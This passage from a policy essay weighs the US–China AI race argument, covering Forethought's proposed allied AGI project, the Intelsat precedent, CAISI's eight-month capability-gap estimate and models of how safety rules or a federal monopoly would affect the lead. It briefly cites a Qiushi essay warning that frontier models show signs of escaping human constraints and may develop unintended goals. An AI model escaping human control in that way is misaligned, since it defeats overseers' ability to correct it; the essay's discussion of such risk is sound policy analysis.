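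Allies matter in this plan mainly as suppliers and customers. Anthropic writes of a lead for "democracies", but in its favorable scenario every leading AI laboratory is in the United States. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling or servicing machines in China, the Netherlands would lose revenue and get no vote on how American companies used the extra time.

### A developer that governments would own

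Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has designed an allied project in which governments would own the developer. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty, which the author expects to be wrong in many details.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. They would ban frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, anyone in a member country who wanted to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations would need the project's approval and have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research.

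The project would have almost exclusive control over frontier AI development. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting models. A company that failed to win the contract could stay in business but would need permission to compete at the frontier.

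The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, and outside investors could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so at least five countries besides the United States would have to agree.

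The requirement for the founders' consent is more important than it looks, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the count included only shares with votes, the American portion would be

52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 68%,

slightly more than two-thirds. The draft treaty leaves out the founders' consent, so under its wording the United States could then decide everything.

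Forethought's proposal includes safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centers down, and each founder would hold only part of the encrypted model. If these safeguards worked, allies would have much less reason to fear a repeat of 1946, when the United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain.

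The author tentatively prefers this project to a purely American one, to regulated private companies and to a project run by the United Nations. By pooling resources, democracies might gain a larger lead over China and could use it to pause development for months at a time. The author concedes that a joint project could be so bureaucratic that it falls behind, or could concentrate too much power. Someone who fears China could therefore argue for or against the project, depending on how well they expect nine governments to run it.

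### How Congress created Comsat

The design draws on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began with a dispute over AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone system. In 1960 AT&T asked regulators for permission to launch a satellite. The government had no policy for such a request, Whalen recounts in *Communications Satellites*.

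Some officials wanted to give the business to the existing communications carriers, which in practice meant AT&T. Others wanted a public agency to run it. Nicholas Katzenbach, then an assistant attorney general, opposed giving the carriers a technology that depended on government rockets and research, but he thought public ownership had no chance in Congress, so he suggested a new private company that would sell shares to anyone.

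In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Nicholas Katzenbach* (1985), Katzenbach recalls how Senator Robert Kerr changed the plan for COMSAT. Kerr warned that carriers with no stake in the company would oppose it and buy no capacity, and that it would "flop". The two men agreed to give the carriers half of the company. AT&T had wanted all of it, and Katzenbach believed that Kerr forced AT&T to accept half.

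Ten Democratic senators held up the bill because they did not trust a semi-private company with public policy. On August 14, 1962, the Senate voted to cut off their debate, for the first time since 1927, according to *Turning Point*. The next day senators set aside a proposal for a government satellite agency by 73 votes to 13, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress*.

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorized a profit-making company that would "not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government". Carriers could own up to half of it. They elected six of its fifteen directors, other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three. No single carrier could vote for more than three directors, which kept AT&T from dominating the board. The act also required the president to supervise the company's foreign dealings and make sure other countries could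 take part.

Intelsat followed on August 20, 1964, when the United States signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how they shared control. Members invested and voted in proportion to their expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. The new American company, Comsat, managed the network. It launched its first satellite in April 1965, and by July 1969 the network covered the world, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

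### What rivalry with Moscow contributed

Two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system. America was behind in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites, so the satellite system looked likely to bring an early victory.

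Rivalry best explains why Washington insisted that the satellite system cover the whole world. Most telephone calls ran between America and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve the developing countries that the two superpowers were competing to influence. Whalen, in *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965*, agrees that the government intervened to show that it was in the space race. But he finds that AT&T and Hughes Aircraft had developed most of the technology privately and that a market already existed. On his account, the government changed who controlled the industry but did not create it.

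Fear of AT&T was at least as important in shaping Comsat. The Kennedy administration expected AT&T to squeeze out competitors, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes the law as "aimed squarely at AT&T". Forethought notes that the Soviet Union lagged in satellite communications and that American officials knew it. The history suggests that a foreign rival can help persuade Congress to charter a single company over the leading firm's objections. But many officials also distrusted AT&T, and Congress let it buy a share of Comsat.

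Comsat's position depended more on technology than on the law, since Congress had allowed for other satellite systems in the national interest. The White House's *Policy Concerning U.S. Assistance in the Development of Foreign Communications Satellite Capabilities* (1967) let officials refuse rockets, satellites and manufacturing methods to countries that would use them in ways that conflicted with a single global system. Allies faced restrictions too, and America launched the Franco-German satellite Symphonie in 1974 only on condition that its owners did not use it commercially. Europe's own rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979. If America withheld AI chips from allies to protect a joint project, it could push them toward independence in the same way.

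America also gave up control sooner than it might have. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, and Comsat stopped managing the network in 1979. The members privatized Intelsat in 2001, when it had strong competitors and the Cold War was over.

### Where the comparison fails

The government had much more power over AT&T than it has over AI developers. AT&T needed a government rocket to reach orbit, whereas private companies own nearly all the advanced AI chips. Kerr's compromise would also be harder to repeat. A carrier that bought shares in Comsat could keep selling calls over its cables, but a frontier developer that joined an exclusive project would give up its main business for a contract or a minority stake.

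Intelsat also preserved competition among manufacturers. Comsat took bids for its satellites, and for the first it chose a design from Hughes over a joint offer from AT&T and RCA. A shared network made commercial sense because a telephone system becomes more useful as it connects more people. AI training doesn't naturally benefit from a single network in this way. Forethought's project would also hire outside companies, but it would be almost the only customer for frontier training, and it might choose a single supplier.

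A dispute over military use nearly prevented the satellite agreement. In early 1964 the Pentagon wanted to reserve part of the system, perhaps half, for the American government. *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a US State Department volume of official papers, records that Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to join on those terms, and that a British diplomat said the European governments considered the idea a "political non-starter". The Pentagon ended up with its own satellites. Governments could not separate military from civilian AI as easily, since a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's.

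America needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realized they lacked the technology, which helped keep the talks short. The Netherlands and Taiwan now have technology that America cannot yet replace. Forethought thinks this makes an agreement more attractive to both sides but probably slower to negotiate. Even with weak partners, the satellite project took eight years to get from Kennedy's commitment to global coverage, while in September 2026 Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

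### A project with China in it

The United States wanted one satellite system for the whole world, so it asked the Soviet Union to take part. The Soviets agreed to talks in February 1964. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended holding them in June, when negotiations with the Europeans would be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". In Geneva, the Soviet delegates objected to American majority control and to the founders' power to set terms for later members. The Soviet Union stayed out and later organized a rival system, Intersputnik, which remained small.

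Forethought would invite China on similar terms. China could buy shares and vote, but it could not be a founder or outvote the United States. Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, and would cut off AI trade with any country that kept training frontier models. Beijing might refuse for the same reasons Moscow did. A refusal would do more damage this time, because China already has companies close to the frontier and the project would face the race it was supposed to end.

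If China joined on equal terms, supporters could no longer justify the project by saying that China would otherwise win. They would have to point to a danger that threatens both countries, such as losing control of AI. Opponents of limits could not use the China argument either, unless they suspected Beijing of keeping a secret laboratory.

The American and Chinese governments are nowhere near a joint project. Each can take part in the incident alerts and the exchange of testing methods discussed in autumn 2026 while still racing as fast as it likes. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but argues that such talks are most productive when America has a large lead. The autumn contacts are mild evidence against that view, since only months earlier Anthropic had called Chinese laboratories "not far behind". The satellite talks are clearer evidence against it, because in 1964 America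 was the only country that had launched communications satellites and Moscow still refused its terms. But an agreement to restrict development would require much more of Beijing than an alert system does, and nobody has tested whether a longer American lead would help secure one.

Britain wants an AI agreement among the G20, which includes China. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these measures would require a joint developer or determine who may train frontier AI.

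Burnham argues from a danger posed by the technology, so his argument applies equally to an agreement that includes China. It does not remove Britain's worry about acting alone. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. He may have other reasons for that order. But if Britain waits for the G20 before regulating its own companies, China and the United States can each delay British law by refusing to agree.

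## Is China racing, and would domestic limits cost the lead?

China's government wants a strong AI industry, and Chinese companies make models that compete with American ones. Those facts are enough for the mild version of the China-race argument, in which AI is one more important industry. The stronger version also depends on two claims that are much harder to establish: that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the United States has a lead it could lose because of a domestic rule.

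### What Beijing wants from AI

Chinese policy documents on AI are mostly about using it. In August 2025 the State Council issued "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer services and public administration. It targets a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 for smart devices, AI agents and similar products. That October the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan endorsed AI Plus and called for "extraordinary measures" to master semiconductors and other key technologies. Neither document makes superintelligence a goal.

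The editor who introduced the English version of Di Dongsheng's *China's AI Strategy* draws the same contrast, calling America's pursuit of superintelligence "messianic" and China's approach more pragmatic. But the editor also says Xi Jinping has an equally messianic belief that AI can fix all of China's problems. Beijing may want AI as much as Washington does, but for different purposes.

Spending figures are further evidence that China, though investing heavily in AI, is not putting everything into being first. American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9.3 billion, according to figures Abiri cites, and America had about ten times as much AI computing power. Private investment excludes state funds and what large companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud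 computing and AI, and the state's third chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan. Even together, these sums are far smaller than the roughly $300 billion that the largest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2025 alone.

Some Chinese companies talk about superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive adopted it as a goal in September 2025. In NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the goal grandiose and said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". By late 2026, that was harder to say of the whole industry. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously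 but not yet superintelligence.

### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, calls the race to superintelligence a fiction, not Chinese competition in general. Good Chinese models and generous state support don't refute this claim, because a country that only wanted a profitable industry and a modern army would have both.

Better evidence of a race would be the level of secrecy and technology control seen in the nuclear arms race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, finds that neither the United States nor China uses that level of either. China's best laboratories even let people download their models for free, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. That would be an odd policy for a state that expected the next few models to decide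 who rules the world. The laboratories probably release their models because they are behind and want customers, so they might stop if they caught up.

On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay signed Qing Yuan that treats superintelligence as a serious danger. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

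Qing Yuan's essay weakens the claim that Beijing would ignore the risk of losing control of AI, but it does not show that Beijing would slow down. It calls for countries to keep AI under human control and draw red lines, but also to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. It condemns unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing export controls and forming small clubs outside the United Nations. It suggests that cooperation begin with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which is a slow way to approach a threat to human survival. Some readers take the essay as the journal's view, not a change of policy.

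Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim therefore still holds for the Chinese state, judging by its public plans and spending, but it has become less secure for the companies. "Fiction" is too strong a word for the milder race. Colin Kahl, a Pentagon official under Biden, told the Carnegie Endowment that if China dominated the world's AI, it would spread models with the Communist Party's values built in. That could happen even if nobody in Beijing had thought about superintelligence. But this worry is about whose models people use, and a safety test in California has little bearing on that.

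### How far behind Chinese models are

In April 2026, the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026). This is the best official estimate of the capability gap.

The evaluators used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores they adapted a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model succeeds with probability

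*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving the five fields equal weight. It then compared the abilities of American and Chinese models by release date. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

Every 200 points on the resulting scale triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

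The gap varied widely by subject. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, within a few points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of translating software into another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some with unpublished questions, even though it works for one of the competing governments.

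The eight-month gap was measured on one model in the spring, and Chinese companies have since released stronger ones. The commentator Zhou Li, in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), reports that Kimi K3, released in July, ranked fourth of 189 models in an evaluation by Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. He also cites a test of finding software flaws on which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5, and concludes that the gap keeps narrowing. He may be right, but his examples are tests on which Chinese models did well, the same kind of selection that made V4 Pro look better than it was. Converting a ranking into months also requires knowing when American models first reached the same score.

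CAISI compared only publicly released models. American developers have at times shared their strongest models only with selected partners, so the gap between the best models in each country may be wider than the published one. It could be narrower if Chinese laboratories were holding back more, but that is less likely because they tend to publish their models.

American developers have already lost part of their lead in market share. *The World Urgently Needs Better AI Governance* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that weekly use of Chinese models has passed that of American ones on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also cites a *Financial Times* report that DoorDash, Siemens and Airbnb had turned to Chinese models. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, so they overstate China's share of the whole market. But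 price is the obvious reason for the switching that is happening. Zhou says Chinese models cost a fraction of what comparable closed American ones do, and exempting American developers from safety reports would not close that gap.

### The rules Chinese companies face

China regulates its AI companies more than people who make the China-race argument usually admit. Under its 2023 measures, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators before offering a chatbot to the public. The chatbot must also uphold "core socialist values", a requirement no American company faces.

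Abiri, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months. Part of the wait was probably for the rules, which took effect on August 15, 2023, about two weeks before Baidu opened the chatbot to everyone. After that, the process sped up. Eleven companies had approval by early September, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri says most leading models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardized.

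The same measures exempt research and any product that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train as powerful a model as it likes, or sell one abroad, without passing the assessment. If the race is for Chinese customers, China's rules therefore weaken the premise that only Americans face limits, but they do little to slow a race for capability.

Chinese policymakers have begun preparing for some of the same extreme risks that worry researchers at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) describes a government safety framework that warns of AI's "self-accelerating trend". Earlier versions were guidance without legal force. The warning could lead to rules on training, but it doesn't yet restrain developers.

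In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would not slow down if America did "complete BS". The public record does not establish that China would slow down. The day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but China's brief account of the meeting gave little detail. Neither government has promised to limit training.

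### What safety rules cost in time

Whether American rules would slow American developers is the premise with the most assertion behind it and the least measurement. Abiri's examples of rules that sped up an industry come mostly from outside AI:

- Britain's financial regulator let new firms test products in a supervised "sandbox", which cut the time to authorization by 40%. The comparison is with the same regulator's ordinary process, so it shows that light regulation is faster than heavy regulation.
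- IBM cut the time it took to clear outside data for use by 58% after adopting common standards on where data comes from. This is a company's report on its own voluntary program.
- In a survey, 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main spur to growth. Abiri presents this as early evidence about AI regulation, but the investors were talking about digital assets.
- The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let the agency charge fees.

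The last example is the most useful. It shows that a regulator with money and deadlines can work much faster than one without them, but 9.9 months is still longer than the eight-month lead that CAISI measured. Anyone who wants the government to approve AI models as it approves drugs needs a faster process than the one Abiri praises.

Abiri also cites a mathematical model of AI regulation by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime, in which minimal regulation is never best for consumers and strict rules are best when foreign competition is strong. The model measures success by consumer welfare, so it cannot settle an argument about national security. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks hit hardest.

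None of these examples measures how long a safety rule delays a frontier model. Baidu's six months comes closest, but the Chinese rule behind it was largely about political speech. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill requiring safety reports, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. They probably would not have done so if they expected the reports to delay their models much, although a large company can also favor a rule because it burdens smaller ones more.

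Without measurements, one can still work out the most that a delay could reduce the American lead. The table compares the delay with an eight-month lead, on the assumption that American developers do nothing during the delay while Chinese developers carry on.

| Limit | Longest delay | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework, as in California's SB 53 | None | 0% |
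| Government access under the order of June 2, 2026 | 30 days | 12% |
| Government access under the May draft | 90 days | 37% |
| The six-month pause proposed in 2023 | 6 months | 75% |
| Approval as slow as a new drug's | 9.9 months | 124% |
| An indefinite ban | No limit | All of it |

Reviews would shorten the lead by less than their combined length, because a developer can start training its next model while officials examine the last one. If every model waits 30 days, each arrives a month late, but the tenth is delayed no more than the first.

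A rule that slows the research itself is different, because its effect accumulates. Suppose it cuts the pace of American progress by a fraction *f* while China keeps its own pace. An eight-month lead then lasts for

*T* = 8 / *f* months.

The lead lasts more than 13 years if *f* is 5%, and a little over two years if it is 30%. These estimates are pessimistic to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, because slower American progress gives them less to copy.

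### Chips, power and capital

Other obstacles are larger than the milder rules. In April 2026 OpenAI suspended a data center project in northeast England planned for 8,000 to 31,000 AI chips. Zhou reports that industrial electricity cost about four times as much in Britain as in America, and that a grid connection could take three to eight years. OpenAI said it would go ahead when energy costs and regulatory conditions were right, so regulation played some part in the decision. But even the shortest wait for a connection was 12 times as long as the 90-day review that David Sacks persuaded Trump to refuse.

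Such waits matter more as demand grows. The consultancy Gartner expected the world's data centers to use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, 26% more than the year before. One delayed site does not hold up a company with many others, and American conditions are better than British ones. Still, an official who wanted to gain American developers a few months would probably do better by getting power lines built than by repealing disclosure laws.

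The evidence on whether chip controls hold China back is mixed. The DeepSeek founder's complaint about the embargo suggests that they do. Abiri thinks they have done little, citing a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation. But that study looked at the companies' research spending and patents, which are poor evidence about what an AI laboratory could train. CAISI's eight-month gap fits either view, since nobody knows how large the gap would be if China could buy chips freely.

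The law professor Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's weakness in technology more on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration than on its digital regulation. Her examples are mainly privacy and competition law, so they are also only indirect evidence about AI safety rules, but her argument is a good answer to the common claim that Europe fell behind because of regulation. The United States had nearly twelve times as much private investment as China in 2024, which gives it considerable room to absorb compliance costs.

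### Would a longer lead last?

Abiri's most important objection is that moving faster cannot secure a lasting lead. In January 2024 the best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers. By February 2025 the difference was 1.7%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. America had far more chips and money throughout. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, published models, and researchers who carry their knowledge between employers.

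These figures exaggerate how fast the lead disappeared. Once both models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores converge however much their abilities differ. More than a year later, CAISI still found a lead of eight months. A short but steady lead also makes each month of delay matter more, which is the opposite of what Abiri wants to show.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out a stronger reply for believers in a decisive race. Once AI does most AI research, the leader's better models build better successors, and a small lead grows too large to close. Past convergence is weak evidence about this, because until recently people did the research. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that such a turning point is plausible.

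But the reply depends on how the acceleration works. If capability doubles every *d* months in both countries and China is *m* months behind, the American model is always 2^(*m*/*d*) times as capable as the Chinese one. With an eight-month lead and an eight-month doubling time, it is twice as capable. If capability instead doubled every two months, the same lead would make it 16 times as capable, but China would still be eight months behind. For the lead to grow in months, American AI would have to speed up American research more than Chinese AI sped up Chinese research, and China would have to be unable to make up the difference through spying and published papers.

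Anthropic once gave investors an early version of this forecast, saying that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterward. But in July 2026, a Chinese model that anyone can download was beating a recent Anthropic model in an independent ranking. The forecast also covered later years, so it could still come true, but the evidence so far doesn't justify expecting a few months' head start to become a permanent lead.

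### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence may come soon and argue that this is the best reason for America not to race. America might lose. The race might also start a war, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to strike first, and because both sides might hand more of their nuclear decisions to machines. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is already a likely place for a crisis. Both countries might also lose control of AI, since it is faster to build a powerful system without making sure it is safe. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem to be racing but might start if it believed America was.

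Suppose a domestic limit on AI raises the chance of a harmful Chinese lead by *p* and lowers the chance of humanity losing control of AI by *q*. If losing control is at least as bad as a harmful Chinese lead, the limit is worth having whenever *q* is larger than *p*. People who make the China-race argument tend to estimate *p* and leave *q* out.

The best answer is that *q* may be small for a limit on America alone. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If American companies stopped and a Chinese one carried on carelessly, the world would face much the same danger a little later. Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded that America should race for a comfortable lead and then give up some of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before America got that far, that a monopoly on superintelligence could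 produce a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for safety. This last point was strong in 2025 but is weaker after the reviews and audits of 2026, although Trump still refused to give up any of the lead for a slowdown.

They are most convincing about safety research, because racing gives a country no reason to hoard it. During the Cold War, America told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. If a testing rule leads to better ways of controlling AI, and developers share them, the rule can make Chinese models safer too. That raises *q* even when the rule binds only Americans.

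### Which limits the premises could defeat

The China-race argument fails against disclosure laws such as SB 53. These laws don't delay models, so they give up almost none of the lead, and even a small benefit justifies them. The argument also fails against rules on particular uses, such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy, because those rules leave developers free to train whatever they like.

Testing before release is a closer case, but a fixed review of about a month would use up at most an eighth of the lead. Rejecting it because of China requires believing both that a month could be decisive and that the tests would catch almost nothing. A 90-day wait needs a better justification, particularly if the lead has shrunk since the spring. SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement had no fixed waiting period, so the argument against them depended on delays from lawsuits and developers' caution,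 which nobody had measured.

The effect of licensing on the lead depends on how long officials can take to decide. If they must decide within a few weeks, the effect is similar to that of testing. If they have no time limit, or take as long as they do to approve drugs, licensing could use up the whole lead, and the premises about China are then a serious reason to reject it or to insist on a deadline.

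A six-month pause would leave America about two months ahead of China, on CAISI's estimate. Losing that much of the lead would be a real drawback, but it might be worthwhile if researchers could use the time to make models much safer, as Amodei now believes. The premises of the China-race argument are strongest against an indefinite American ban, because Chinese laboratories are close enough to catch up and China's own rules would not stop them.

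## How the argument would be used for and against an exclusive project

Suppose Congress were considering a bill that would let only one federally chartered project train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. The threshold comes from the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate that xAI used about 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, then the largest known model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that frontier training runs have grown four- or fivefold a year, so the bill would soon cover every new frontier model. Companies could still train smaller models and sell their existing ones.

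The companies left out of the project would face an indefinite ban, but American AI development might not slow down at all. Those companies and the bill's backers could therefore both argue from the premise that China must not lead.

### The excluded companies' case

The companies would say that competition produced the American lead. Each developer tries its own methods and borrows what works elsewhere, so one company's mistake does the country little harm. If a single project chose the wrong method, no other American developer could legally train a frontier model to show that another method worked better. Chinese laboratories would meanwhile keep publishing models that anyone can download. Unless the project licensed its own models, the best model American companies could build on might be Chinese within a year or two.

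They would also warn that, in a merger, researchers would spend months moving, waiting for security clearances and arguing about whose code to keep. The chips would be hard to combine too. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic rents Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's, and that engineers have to adapt their software to each kind.

An exclusive project would lose some of its staff. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that constant surveillance and computers cut off from the internet could deter top researchers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that a large fraction of the people it would need are Chinese nationals. If the project barred them, America would lose their work and some might go to Chinese laboratories, but admitting them would undermine the promise of better security.

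Finally, the companies would predict that a merger would create bureaucracy. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) partly supports them, finding that a centralized project would probably be more bureaucratic and could produce fewer new ideas. But Forethought calls the paper a rough research note. Neither it nor the other two papers estimate how much delay a merger would cause, so the companies would be asking Congress to trust their judgment.

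### The backers' case

Supporters of the bill would reply that America has the most chips but divides them among rival developers. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho calculate that consolidation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have, or about one year's growth at recent rates. If the government also spent as large a share of GDP as it did on the Apollo program, about $244 billion a year, the project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, and two years ahead of the trend.

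Private spending has since passed the level in the Apollo comparison. By May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's companies to be spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers. Backers of a government project could hardly promise to outspend that, so they would have to rely on pooling.

Epoch AI's rough figures suggest that pooling would still make a large difference. At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers with the most computing power together had the equivalent of about six million Nvidia H100 chips, or three to four times OpenAI's 1.7 million. But many of those chips run products for customers, and to train with all of them, the project would have to shut down the products whose revenue pays for them. The market also moves chips to the companies that want them most. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus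 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

Backers would add that five companies now repeat many of the same experiments and train similar models. A single project could do the work once and bring together researchers who had each solved part of the problem. This is plausible, but some of the duplication serves as a useful check. Forethought notes that competitors have reasons to scrutinize one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

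The backers' other main claim is that one project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and would get the government's best protection. They could point to a case at OpenAI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the company discovered an alleged spy, a Saudi national whom the FBI has arrested. But a national project could also hire a spy, and a very large one would have more people and buildings to watch. Forethought concludes that the model would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal it. It expects more benefit against less capable thieves. It also sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies, though it admits it lacks security expertise.

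### An illustrative model of the lead

The disagreement about speed can be put into a simple formula. Let *L* be the present American lead in months, *d* the months of progress lost in the transition, and *T* the whole period. Let *s* be the project's speed after the transition and *r* China's speed over the whole period, both relative to today's pace. The project then makes *s*(*T* − *d*) months of progress while China makes *rT*, so

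new lead = *L* + *s*(*T* − *d*) − *rT*.

The table uses CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead and a period of two years. The other values are illustrative guesses.

| Case | *d* | *s* | *r* | Lead after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bill, both countries keep today's pace | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Project, China keeps its pace | 6 | 1.2 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Project, China slows by a fifth | 6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 10.4 |
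| Project, China speeds up by a fifth | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Project gains a full year from pooling, China keeps its pace | 6 | 1.67 | 1 | 14 |
| Project loses six more months to an attack, China keeps its pace | 12 | 1.2 | 1 | −1.6 |

A project that works 20% faster than today's companies therefore loses ground if China keeps its pace, because it has only 18 working months to make up for the six it lost. At that speed it would need three years to restore the original eight-month lead. Anyone who thinks a few months could decide the race should worry most about the end of the transition, when the project would be only two months ahead.

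If China slows down, the lead grows to 10.4 months, but this counts in the bill's favor only if the bill caused the slowdown. If tighter chip controls would have cut Chinese speed to 0.8 of today's pace anyway, the lead would have reached 12.8 months without the bill. The project would then have reduced the lead by 2.4 months, the same as when China keeps its pace. On these numbers, the bill widens the lead only if it lowers Chinese speed by more than a tenth of today's pace, for example by leaving Chinese developers less to copy.

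The backers have a stronger case if pooling brings larger gains. The 14-month lead assumes that the extra year of computing power in Berg and Ho's estimate turns entirely into better models. Berg and Ho warn against assuming this, because researchers need time for experiments and trial runs before a much larger training run, however many chips they have. If half of the extra year turned into progress, the six months gained would cancel the six months lost.

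The formula also leaves out a good deal:

- It measures the lead as a single number. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are also competing along other axes of progress, and a project could win on capability while American companies lost customers.
- It keeps both speeds constant after the transition. If AI does more and more of the research, speed will depend on how good each country's models already are, and a six-month stall could cost far more than six months.
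- It treats *s* and *r* as independent, although theft would turn some American progress into Chinese progress.
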